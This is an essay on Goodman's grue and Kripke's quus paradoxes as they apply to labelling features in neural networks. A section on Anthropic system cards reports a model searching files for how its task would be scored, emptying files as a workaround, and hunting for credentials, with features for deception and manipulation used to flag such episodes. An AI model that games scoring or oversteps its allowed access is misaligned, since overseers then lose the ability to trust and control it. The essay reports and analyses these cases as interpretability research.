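# Grue, Quus and What a Neural Feature Means: Why Finite Examples Do Not Fix a Concept's Extension

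## How many concepts fit the same examples

People learn most concepts from examples, and every set of examples is finite. A child who has met fifty dogs has good evidence for the concept "dog". If none of the fifty was very large and the child has never met a wolf, the same animals also fit "dog or wolf" and "dog that weighs less than 60 kilograms". Concepts that agree on every examined case but differ on some unexamined one are *rival concepts*. When the evidence fits two or more rivals equally well, philosophers say it *underdetermines* the concept. Nelson Goodman showed this for predictions with his invented colour word "grue", and Saul Kripke showed it for meaning with an invented arithmetical function, "quus". The same problem now arises in the study of neural networks, where researchers look at examples that activate part of a network and then name that part.

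### Networks, activations, features and labels

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Developers choose the training procedure and the examples, but they have to find out afterwards what the network learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal computations), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not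 what they learn."

An activation is the value that one unit inside the network takes for one input. Activations change from input to input, while the weights stay fixed. A layer with 4,000 units produces 4,000 activations, which researchers often treat as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. They can then measure how far the point lies along any direction in that space by taking a weighted sum of the activations.

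A feature is a component of a network's internal activity, such as a unit or a direction, that someone treats as standing for something in the input. Early work looked for features in single units, but many units respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share units. Researchers therefore now tend to look for features in directions instead. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. Each entry is a candidate feature. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature's activation must predict the presence of a given concept and have a causal bearing on it. This definition requires a concept to start from, and the looser one does not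 determine which concept that should be.

A label is the description that someone gives to a feature. Usually the observer runs the network on a large collection of inputs, ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature, looks at the top ten to fifty, and writes a phrase that covers them. Sometimes a language model writes the phrase. Sometimes the observer instead starts from a concept, prepares pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the concept is present, and looks for a feature that responds to only one input in each pair. A careful observer will also raise or lower the feature's activation and see how the network's output changes.

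Barez and colleagues write that a unit corresponds to the concept of blue if it has a large activation whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related matters when someone manipulates it. These conditions are reasonable, but the first two cover every possible input, and an observer only ever has some of those inputs. The word and the colour also do not always occur together. Nothing is blue in colour when someone is "feeling blue", and a sentence can describe a blue sky without using the word. An observer whose texts all use "blue" for the colour cannot tell a unit for the word from a unit for the colour.

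### Extension and meaning

The extension of a concept is the set of all cases it applies to, seen and unseen. The extension of "dog" includes every dog, whether or not anyone has photographed it. In a language model, a case is a word together with the text around it, because the concept "financial institution" applies to "bank" in some sentences but not in others.

Two descriptions can have the same extension but different meanings. On a flat surface, every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, yet a person could understand one description without the other. So somebody who knew the whole extension of a feature might still have to choose between descriptions. Finite examples fail to fix even the extension, which is enough to show that they fail to fix the meaning.

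Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts, such as "a dog". They add that some of a network's concepts may have no natural description in human language. Such a concept can still have an extension, but any short label for it would be at best an approximation.

### The size of the gap

A toy case allows an exact count. Let every possible case consist of the answers to 20 yes/no questions: does it have fur, does it bark, is it outdoors, and so on. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ different cases. An extension includes or excludes each of them, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible extensions. Now let a teacher go through 1,000 different cases and mark each as in or out, without a single mistake. Each mark halves the number of extensions still in play, because half of them included that case and half did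 not. The marks leave 1,047,576 cases open, and the number of extensions that fit all of them perfectly is

$$\frac{2^{1{,}048{,}576}}{2^{1{,}000}} = 2^{1{,}047{,}576}.$$

Written out, that number has 315,352 digits. A teacher who marked every case but ten would still leave 1,024 extensions standing.

For any case the teacher has not marked, exactly half of the extensions that fit the examples include it, whatever marks the teacher gave the other cases. Each fitting extension can be paired with another that differs only on the unmarked case and so also fits the examples. A majority vote among all the fitting extensions would therefore tie on every new case.

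Nearly all of these extensions are poor candidates for the teacher's concept. A typical one disagrees with that concept on about half of the open cases, some 524,000 of them, and follows no pattern that a person could state. But it fits the 1,000 marks as well as the teacher's concept does, so discarding it requires a preference that doesn't come from the marks.

Such preferences narrow the candidates a great deal. Consider a learner who entertains only concepts that, for each of the 20 questions, require a yes, require a no or ignore the answer, for example "has fur, barks, anything else goes". That leaves $3^{20}$ candidates, about 3.5 billion, and 21 well-chosen cases, each marked yes or no, are always enough to single out one of them. But if all the teacher's cases are outdoors, no mark can separate a candidate that ignores "outdoors" from an otherwise identical one that requires it.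 Both are short and sensible, so a learner could easily end up with either, which makes such rivals more worrying than the nonsensical ones.

Real inputs are much larger than the toy ones. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so any training set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures.

### Three questions about a "dog" feature

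Suppose a researcher runs an image network on a large collection of photographs and looks at the 50 that activate one feature most strongly. All 50 show dogs, so the researcher labels the feature "dog". The pictures also fit "dog or wolf", "dog's face" and, if all the dogs happen to be on leads, "furry animal on a lead". This raises three different questions about the feature, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

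The *learning question* is which of the rival concepts the network acquired from its training data. The evidence is the whole training set, perhaps a million pictures, so the researcher's 50 matter very little. If the training set contained no wolves, "dog" and "dog or wolf" would have worked equally well throughout training. If it contained thousands of wolves with their own label, training pushed the network to separate them from dogs somewhere, though not necessarily in this feature.

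The *reading question* is which of the rival labels a researcher should give to a feature already in the network. Training is over and the weights no longer change, so the researcher can find out whether the feature responds to a given wolf picture by trying it, but doesn't have time to try every picture. Each of the two questions can have evidence that the other lacks. A million training pictures may have ruled out "furry animal on a lead" when the 50 do not, and the researcher can make up test pictures that look like nothing in the training set.

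Picking the 50 pictures from the top of the activation ranking makes the feature harder to interpret. A feature that reaches 9 on dogs might reach 4 on foxes and 2 on fur coats, and an observer who looks only at the top of the ranking misses these weaker activations. Activations come in degrees, but an extension either includes a thing or doesn't, so the observer also has to choose a cut-off before the feature has an extension. Researchers have measured how well labels based on top-ranked examples hold up on wider data.

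The *correctness question* is what makes one of the feature's activations an error rather than part of what the feature means. Suppose the feature responds strongly to a photograph of a mop. The response is a mistake if the feature's extension is the set of dogs, but correct if the extension also includes certain mops. Further observation will not settle which extension is right. Even a complete list of the pictures that activate the feature would include the mop without showing whether it belongs there. To call the mop an error, the researcher needs a standard from outside the list, such as the purpose of the training or the use that later layers make of the signal. Taking the list itself as the extension rules out error altogether, which is strange for a component that is supposed to represent something. Philosophers of mind call this the disjunction problem, because of concepts such as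 "dog or mop".

### Named features as evidence

Developers rely on feature labels when they assess their models. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report of its tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the model and used contrasting pairs to find features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, recorded each feature's highest activation on each transcript, and flagged those in the top one per cent relative to a reference set. In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activated while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt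 and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated as it planned this. Anthropic took the activation as a sign that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong, and worried that training on such episodes could encourage misbehaviour elsewhere.

The inference works if the feature's extension is wrongdoing that the model attributes to itself. It fails if the feature responds to any passage about irreversible damage, or to the vocabulary of regret. Nobody has shown that either of these alternatives is correct. But the evidence that Anthropic prints beside the episode consists of the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the output words it most promotes, which is largely the same sort of evidence as the 50 dog pictures.

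In the same procedure, Anthropic removed groups of transcripts in which a feature had activated for "uninteresting reasons", for instance because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. When a deception feature activates while the model reads a spy novel, the activation is a false alarm if the label means "the model is deceiving someone" and correct if it means "the text is about deception". The filter makes sense in a search for misconduct, but it gives the label a narrower meaning in the reported episodes than the feature's full record of activations would support.

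Anthropic looked beyond the top examples for some features, and in one case this changed the interpretation. Its researchers moderately amplified a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where the model was hunting for credentials. The model hunted less because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the hunting, because the model never considered the risky route. The researchers concluded that the feature appears to encode a negative connotation as well as the risky action itself, which its label does not suggest.

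Anthropic also trained a version of the model to turn activations into sentences. It warns that these descriptions can contain invented details, but treats a concept's repeated appearance in them as solid evidence that the model represents it. Repetition is a good guard against noise, but a weaker one against a rival concept that would have produced the same sentences in the same places. Two months later, in the summary of its card for a successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. An audit based on such a statement depends on an answer to the reading question.

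### Candidate tie-breakers

Since the examples fit all the rival concepts, anything that favours one of them, a *tie-breaker*, must come from elsewhere. One candidate is the mechanism, the computation in the weights that turns a picture into an activation. An observer can try to trace it, and might find that the "dog" feature draws on earlier features for snouts and ears, or on one for grass. Another is the training data, which may contain the wolves that the 50 pictures lack, and in which some kinds of picture occur far more often than others. The last is simplicity, since a learner or an observer may prefer whichever concept is shorter to state, such as "dog" over "dog or wolf".

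## Goodman's argument about green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman developed *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman, 1983) from lectures he gave at the University of London in May 1953. In it, he asked which past regularities entitle people to expect more of the same. His answer depends on the words people use to describe what they have seen, so it bears on labels as well as predictions.

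### From Hume's problem to Goodman's

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, pointed out that past observations never logically guarantee anything about the next one. Bread has nourished people until today, but no contradiction follows if it poisons them tomorrow. People expect nourishment anyway, which Hume attributed to habit. When they have often seen one kind of event follow another, they come to expect the second whenever they see the first. His critics complained that habit explains why people make predictions but not what justifies them.

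Goodman took Hume's side. He argued that nobody justifies the rules of deduction from outside. People keep a rule if it agrees with the inferences they accept, keep an inference if it agrees with the rules, and adjust both until they fit. He thought induction needs no other kind of justification, so the remaining task is to distinguish valid predictions from invalid ones. Goodman found Hume's account of this too vague because it overlooks that some regularities produce expectations and others do not. For example, every word Goodman's audience had heard him say came before the final sentence of his lecture, but nobody concluded that every word they would hear from him would too. Similarly, a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in the lecture room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men there are third sons.

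Logical form alone cannot draw this line. Suppose that evidence supports any hypothesis that entails it, and also supports whatever follows from a hypothesis it supports. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be two unrelated statements. The conjunction "$S_1$ and $S_2$" entails $S_1$, so $S_1$ supports the conjunction. The conjunction also entails $S_2$, so $S_1$ supports $S_2$, and any statement supports any other. The logician Carl Hempel had worked out more careful definitions that avoid this result, but Goodman's emerald example shows that even a careful definition fails if it depends only on the logical form of the statements.

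### The emeralds

Let $t$ be a future time, say the start of 2036. An object is grue if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or if it is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because all of them were examined before $t$, they are all grue too. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green", they also support "all emeralds are grue", which has the same form and has passed the same tests. But if an emerald is not examined before $t$, the first hypothesis implies that it is green and the second implies that it is blue.

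The second hypothesis can be true without any emerald changing colour, if miners happen to bring up the green emeralds before 2036 and the blue ones afterwards. The argument also works with properties other than blue. Goodman defined "grund", which applies to things examined up to $t$ that are green and to other things that are round, and every examined emerald is grund as well. By choosing a suitable word, a person can make the same emeralds support any prediction about the rest.

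Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Green" is clearly projectible and "grue" is not, and his "new riddle of induction" is to explain why. This differs from Hume's problem, which would remain even if people agreed on which regularity the future should continue. Proving that the future resembles the past would not solve Goodman's riddle, because green emeralds after 2036 would resemble past emeralds in being green, and blue ones would resemble them in being grue.

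### Why the mention of a time doesn't settle it

Most people first object that "grue" is a trick word with a date hidden in its definition. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the colours. Write $E(x)$ for "somebody examines $x$ before $t$". Then

$$\text{grue}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \wedge \text{green}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg E(x) \wedge \text{blue}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{bleen}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \wedge \text{blue}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg E(x) \wedge \text{green}(x)\big)$$

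These two lines imply two more:

$$\text{green}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \wedge \text{grue}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg E(x) \wedge \text{bleen}(x)\big)$$

$$\text{blue}(x) \iff \big(E(x) \wedge \text{bleen}(x)\big) \vee \big(\neg E(x) \wedge \text{grue}(x)\big)$$

A green emerald examined in 2030 is grue, so it meets the first half of the definition of "green" in the third line. A green emerald first seen in 2040 is bleen, so it meets the second half. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. A rule against predicates that mention a time therefore excludes "grue" in English and "green" in their language, and whoever applies it still needs a reason to start from English. An appeal to simplicity has the same problem, since "grue" is short in a language that has the word.

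The philosopher Richard Swinburne looked for an asymmetry between green and grue that doesn't depend on definitions. A person in a sealed room without a clock can tell whether a stone is green but not whether it is grue. This shows that human eyes track green rather than grue, but it doesn't answer Goodman's question, because it doesn't show that the unexamined emeralds will also be green.

Swinburne's point has more force for a neural network. A trained network's weights stay fixed, so a photograph that doesn't reveal its date produces the same activation before and after any $t$, and an image feature can't change what it responds to based on the date alone. A language model's feature could, because text often reveals when someone wrote it. But most of the rival interpretations that an observer of the "dog" feature struggles to rule out don't involve dates. "Dog" and "dog or wolf" differ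 over what is in the picture, and a network can compute either from the pixels.

### The record of past use

Goodman's own solution starts by discarding hypotheses that have no positive cases, at least one negative case, or no open cases left. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both remain. When two remaining hypotheses conflict, he favors the one whose predicate is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have more often used it, or another predicate with the same extension, to make predictions that they went on to test. People have used "green" this way many times and "grue" hardly ever, so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one. Goodman concluded that "the roots of inductive validity are to be found in our use of language."

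On Goodman's account, which predictions are valid depends partly on which predicates a community has used in the past. A community that had always spoken of grue and bleen would have an equally good record for "grue" and would be equally entitled to expect blue emeralds. Goodman could accept this, since he had already argued that rules of inference are justified only by their agreement with practice. He also answered the worry that entrenchment blocks new scientific vocabulary, arguing that a new predicate can inherit standing from established ones to which it is suitably related. Neither reply gives a reason to think that the English speakers, rather than the grue speakers, will be right about the emeralds of 2040. Entrenchment describes which predictions people count as valid but does not explain why those predictions succeed.

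A network has no history of word use, except in the sense that a language model learns from text that other people wrote. Training does strengthen features that helped to reduce errors on early examples, which resembles a good record. A community can have a record with "green" and none with "grue" because it has used only the first word. But a feature's activation on a dog during training counts equally as a use of "dog" and of "dog or wolf", so it can't entrench one over the other. Entrenchment can explain why the researcher labels the feature "dog", but it gives no reason to think that the feature's extension matches the label.

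### Innate similarity

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine connects Goodman's puzzle with something older than language, "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", that is, for groups of things that resemble one another. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such innate sense of similarity, no creature could form a habit, because every new stimulus would be as much like the old one as any other. People project "green" because two green emeralds look alike to them in a way that a green and a blue one do not. Quine explains why this sense of similarity works by natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce.

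But that selection all happened before $t$. A creature that expected emeralds to stay green and one that expected them to stay grue would have done equally well until now, so selection cannot have favoured the first over the second. Quine accepted that his explanation relies on biology and therefore on induction. He thought that nobody can justify science from outside it, and that it is reasonable to use one part of our knowledge to explain the success of another. In his view, a mature science replaces innate similarity with standards from its own best theories, as when chemists group substances by composition rather than appearance.

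Quine's proposal carries over to networks better than entrenchment does, because a network has a similarity structure that an observer can measure by running two pictures through it and computing the distance between their activations at some layer. Part of this structure comes from the design. Many image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so they treat a dog on the left much like a dog on the right even before training. The rest comes from training, and separately trained networks can end up with different similarity structures.

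Human and network similarity partly overlap. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that networks had confidently classified as familiar objects. When asked to choose which of the offered labels a computer had assigned, people did well above chance for most kinds of image, though this is far easier than predicting the label unaided. This much agreement still leaves plenty of room for a network feature that treats dogs and wolves, or dogs and certain mops, as near neighbours.

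### Properties that are natural in themselves

Quine's account makes green special to us. David Lewis, in his 1983 article *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that some properties, which he called natural, are special whether or not anyone notices them. Objects that share a natural property really resemble each other. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the fundamental ones. Green is fairly unnatural, since many different surfaces reflect light in ways that look green, but grue is even less natural because its definition needs everything that green's does, plus blue and a date. The grue speaker's complaint about languages no longer matters, because Lewis measures the length of a definition from the fundamental properties, not from the words a community happens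 to have.

Other philosophers give natural kinds a similar role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, realists hold that scientific inferences are legitimate because real and independent kinds exist, and many take the chemical elements as the paradigm. This suits the copper example, since copper is an element and the men in Goodman's lecture room don't form a kind.

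Experiments have not shown that green is a more natural property than grue, because their results so far also fit grue-like versions of every law. Lewis answered that naturalness is worth assuming because it helps explain laws, resemblance and other things in philosophy, and that preferring natural properties is part of being a reasonable thinker at all. This tells us what the difference between green and grue consists in, but it would not help someone who favored the wrong properties discover the mistake. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, doubts that there is any useful class of natural kinds. He sides with Goodman's view that "there are only relevant kinds", meaning kinds that serve some habit, tradition or purpose.

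Lewis's proposal would help with the correctness question for features. If a feature responds to dogs and to one particular mop, it would stand for dogs, because "dog or that mop" is a less natural property, and its response to the mop would be an error. Lewis did use naturalness in this way to choose between interpretations of people's words and thoughts. However, the natural property is not always the one named in the feature's label. Many biologists class the dog as a subspecies of the grey wolf, so "dog or wolf" may be a more natural concept than "dog". And nothing in a network's training requires its features to match natural properties if some other pattern in the pictures is enough for the task.

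### Concepts as convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher and cognitive scientist, described similarity geometrically in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, with similar things close together. He proposes that a natural concept corresponds to a *convex* region, one that contains every point lying between any two of its points. If two shades are both green, then so is any shade between them. To get convex regions, a learner only has to remember one typical example of each concept and assign every new case to the nearest. A handful of examples can then fix an entire extension, provided that the space is already in place.

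Grue fails the test in the ordinary space. Let $h$ run from $-1$ for blue to $+1$ for green, and let $s$ be positive for things examined before $t$ and negative for the rest, with $|s|$ as the distance from $t$. Something is grue if $h$ and $s$ have the same sign ($hs > 0$). The points $(1,\ 0.2)$ and $(-0.2,\ -1)$ are both grue. The point halfway between them, $(0.4,\ -0.4)$, is green and falls after $t$, so it is not grue. The green region, $h > 0$, contains every point between any two of its points.

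But the grue speaker can choose different axes. Let $h' = hs$ and keep $s$. Now grue is the region $h' > 0$, which is convex, while green is the region $h's > 0$, which is not. So convexity favours green only if $h$ is the right axis and $h'$ is the wrong one. Gärdenfors can reply that the choice of axis is an empirical matter. Psychologists can work out people's quality spaces from their similarity judgements, and in those spaces hue is an axis and $hs$ isn't. This is a fair reply for people, but it makes the case for green depend on similarity judgements, as Quine's account does.

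Networks make the difficulty concrete, because each layer draws a new space. Consider the number

$$f = |h+s| - |h-s|,$$

which is positive exactly when $h$ and $s$ have the same sign. A network can compute it with four units, since $|a| = \max(a,0) + \max(-a,0)$, and taking the larger of a number and zero is the simple nonlinear step that many networks use. In the space of those four units, the grue things are the ones on one side of a flat boundary, and a region of this sort is always convex. The same applies to any feature that researchers define as a direction in a layer with a cut-off value: by construction, the activations beyond the cut-off form a convex region. Convexity within a layer therefore excludes no label for such a feature. Convexity in a space of human similarity would exclude some of them, but "dog that weighs less than 60 kilograms" would pass there as easily as "dog"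 does.

### How the sample came about

Frank Jackson, an Australian philosopher, argued in 1975 that the trouble with "grue" lies in how the predicate relates to the way people collected their evidence, rather than in the predicate itself, where others had looked for it. Suppose that every lobster someone has seen was red because it had been cooked. That person should not conclude that live lobsters are red, since the lobsters they saw would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. Jackson's condition is that one may project a property from a sample only if the things in it would still have had that property without whatever marks them out as the sample. A green emerald that somebody examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it. It would not have been grue, because an unexamined thing is grue only if it is blue.

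Goodman's "emerose" is a counterexample to this version. It applies to emeralds examined before $t$ and to roses examined later, and every emerose examined so far is green. These stones would have been green even if nobody had examined them, so the condition seems to permit the conclusion that all emeroses are green, including roses examined after $t$. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter added the requirement that the examined things would still have belonged to the population in question if they had not been examined. This blocks the faulty inference, because an unexamined emerald is not an emerose. But the inference returns if we define the population as "emeralds and unexamined roses", because the examined emeralds would still have belonged to it. The problem there is an ordinary unrepresentative sample, since the examined things can never include one of the roses.

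The more general complaint is that the grue speaker has counterfactuals too. He will insist that an examined emerald would have been grue, and so not green, if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that if the grue speaker uses "would have been" as everybody else does, he is claiming that the colour of stones depends on whether people examine them, which conflicts with well-supported physical theory about light and minerals. Christopher Dorst offers a more radical position, in which the grue speaker accepts the same physics but judges differently which possible situations are most similar to the real one. Warren replies that somebody who used "similar" in this way would mean something different by it, and by "would", and so would not be contradicting other people.

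Warren's first answer seems the stronger of the two, though it relies on background theory that scientists arrived at by projecting some predicates and not others. Warren accepts that this theory also needs an explanation, and thinks the explanation will come from how well the theory accounts for the world in general, not from a further argument against "grue". So Jackson's condition works well for someone who already has many beliefs about the world and wants to know whether to trust a particular sample, but it doesn't give a starting point to someone who has none.

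Researchers who label features are in that position. The 50 dog pictures were sampled because they activated the feature most strongly, and they may have done so because they showed dogs especially clearly, so they are like the cooked lobsters. Drawing pictures at random from the whole range of activations would reduce the problem, and we can see why without a theory of natural concepts. But if the collection contains no wolves, random sampling will not find one, and the researcher is left with something like the emeralds and the unexamined roses.

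### Patterns that people cannot see

"Grue" is a made-up predicate that no creature projects, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that image networks do project predicates which people cannot recognise, and that some of these predicates work. His evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a network go wrong. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. An adversarial example made for one network often produces the same wrong answer in others. This would not happen if the mistakes came from memorising accidental details of the training pictures, as researchers at first assumed.

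Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019. For a task with two classes, write $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ for the class of a picture $x$, and let a pattern be any function $f$ that turns the picture into a number. The pattern is useful if its value tends to agree in sign with the class across the training distribution, and robust if the agreement survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make within some allowed set $\Delta$:

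$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A pattern can meet the first condition and fail the second. To find out whether networks rely on such patterns, the researchers altered pictures slightly until a trained network put them in a different class, and then relabelled them with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to any person was now labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures, and it recognised cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance. The alterations must have contained something that real cat pictures also contain. In a second experiment, they removed the non-robust patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the resulting pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures.

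Buckner takes this as a reason to reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine defended innate similarity on the practical ground that projecting the predicates people find natural has served them well. This does not show that other predicates fail. If a network can predict successfully from patterns that no person finds natural, then a follower of Quine who cares about prediction should be willing to use them. Buckner speculates that such patterns might help explain why networks succeed at tasks that people find intractable, such as predicting how proteins fold.

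The comparison with grue holds only in part. Grue agrees with green on every examined emerald and then, as everyone expects, gives a false prediction, whereas non-robust patterns give true predictions on new photographs and fail on pictures constructed to make them fail. These patterns show that a concept can be projectible without being natural to us. That is a problem for anyone who used human judgments of similarity as the test of projectibility, but it doesn't show that those judgments are a bad guide. The evidence that the patterns are projectible is also limited, because researchers test a network on pictures held back from the same source as the training set. The hypothesis "all emeralds are grue" would also pass every test on stones held back from those examined before 2036.

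Buckner warns against concluding that whatever predicts well must be a real property of the objects. It may instead be an *artifact*, a by-product of the method of observation that carries information without belonging to the thing observed. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source was, but there was no flare in the scene. Similarly, on one of Buckner's cycling routes, sunlight flickering through the trees of a particular forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot in the visual field. The aura indicated that he was in that forest, but it was not a feature of the forest. He proposes three ways to recognise artifacts in networks: working out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether very different learning methods find the same pattern, and checking whether changing the pattern in the world has the expected effects. In the cycling example,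 medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the forest.

Later work has confirmed the 2019 experiments but found that they show less than they seemed to. The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies the same year, and Buckner reports that even sceptical groups replicated the main findings. In one reply, Gabriel Goh distinguished two ways in which a useful non-robust pattern can arise. It can combine many patterns that are each nearly useless, or it can mix a robust, useful pattern with a useless one. Buckner sees little reason to keep the mixed kind in science, since the robust pattern inside it works better. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about real pictures. So some adversarial examples exploit useful patterns, while others result from faults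 in one network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues ran a test close to Buckner's second check. They tested whether non-robust patterns that help networks trained on labelled pictures also help networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. These patterns helped little, whereas robust ones carried over well. They concluded that the non-robust patterns are closer to shortcuts of one training method than to general properties of the pictures. If so, training on labelled pictures plays roughly the role for these networks that the flickering light played for Buckner on his bicycle, and an observer who found such a pattern behind a "dog" feature would have learned more about the training method than about dogs.

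## Kripke's argument about plus and quus

Goodman took for granted that people know what "green" and "grue" mean, and asked which word they may use to make predictions. Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that somebody means green, and not grue, by "green". He presented the question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke called it Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" and suspected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of all his formulations, so philosophers often credit the argument to an imaginary "Kripkenstein". The same question arises for a neural network feature when someone asks which of its activations are errors.

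### The sum 68 + 57

Kripke imagines a person who has added many pairs of numbers, all of them smaller than 57. Nobody has added every number, so some limit of this kind exists for everyone. Now she has to work out 68 + 57. She gets 125, checks it, and gets 125 again. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because the function she has always called "plus" is really *quus*:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

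Plus and quus give the same result for every pair of numbers she has ever added, so her past answers do not rule out the sceptic's suggestion that she meant quus. If she did, and wants to keep using the word as before, she should now say 5.

The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but questions which function the speaker has meant by "plus". The sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and lets her cite anything she has ever done, said or thought. Kripke called the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild", but argued that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), he required this fact to make plus, rather than quus, the function she meant, and to show why she is justified in answering 125. If no fact meets these conditions for her past use of the word, none meets them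 for her present use either, and the sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by any word.

Learning a general rule instead of a list of answers doesn't settle whether she meant plus or quus. The rule might be to count out $x$ marbles, count out $y$ more, push the heaps together and count them all. But she has counted only a limited number of heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless the heap was made by joining two others, one of which held at least 57 marbles. In that case the answer is 5. Any further rule about how to understand "count" would raise the same question. A mental image doesn't help either, because a remembered sample of green is also a sample of grue.

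### Meaning and prediction

Quus and grue both match a familiar concept in every case so far and differ from it in later ones, but they raise different problems. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), the philosopher Ruth Millikan points out that Goodman's puzzle belongs to the theory of knowledge, while Kripke's is about what having a definite meaning consists in. Somebody who could see every emerald there will ever be would not need Goodman's advice about prediction. She would still have to answer Kripke's sceptic, who grants her all the facts and asks which of them makes "green" mean green.

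A feature can raise both the problem of prediction and the problem of correctness. A complete table of its activations would make prediction trivial but, as with the mop, would not settle which activations are correct. In answering Kripke, philosophers have mostly looked for something that does distinguish mistakes from correct uses, so each of their answers is worth trying on a network.

### Dispositions and very large numbers

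A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On the dispositional account, a person means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum, and quus if she is disposed to answer with the quum. This seems to answer the sceptic, since the person was already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked.

Kripke's first objection is that her dispositions cover only a limited range of numbers. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can define a function, which Kripke calls skaddition, that agrees with addition for all the numbers she could handle in a lifetime and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit both functions equally well.

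The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that no one could test. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay on the way there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object. But a person who could add numbers of any length would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not show that she has the potential to be world champion.

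Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, describes a more detailed answer from Jared Warren. A person can give small sums directly, and she can work out that 1,091 + 2,906 is 3,997 by going through the columns. If the numbers had a billion digits, she would die before finishing, but she could do any one of the steps. Warren says that she therefore has a *composite* disposition to give the sum. Each step adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so she has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different steps to master. A finite person can therefore have composite dispositions for infinitely many sums, provided that the steps are linked in the right way. The sceptic can propose another way of linking them, such as a rule that follows the columns for a billion places and then writes 5. Warren can reply that nothing in her habits corresponds to the extra clause, but he concedes that this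 part of the problem depends on the problem of mistakes.

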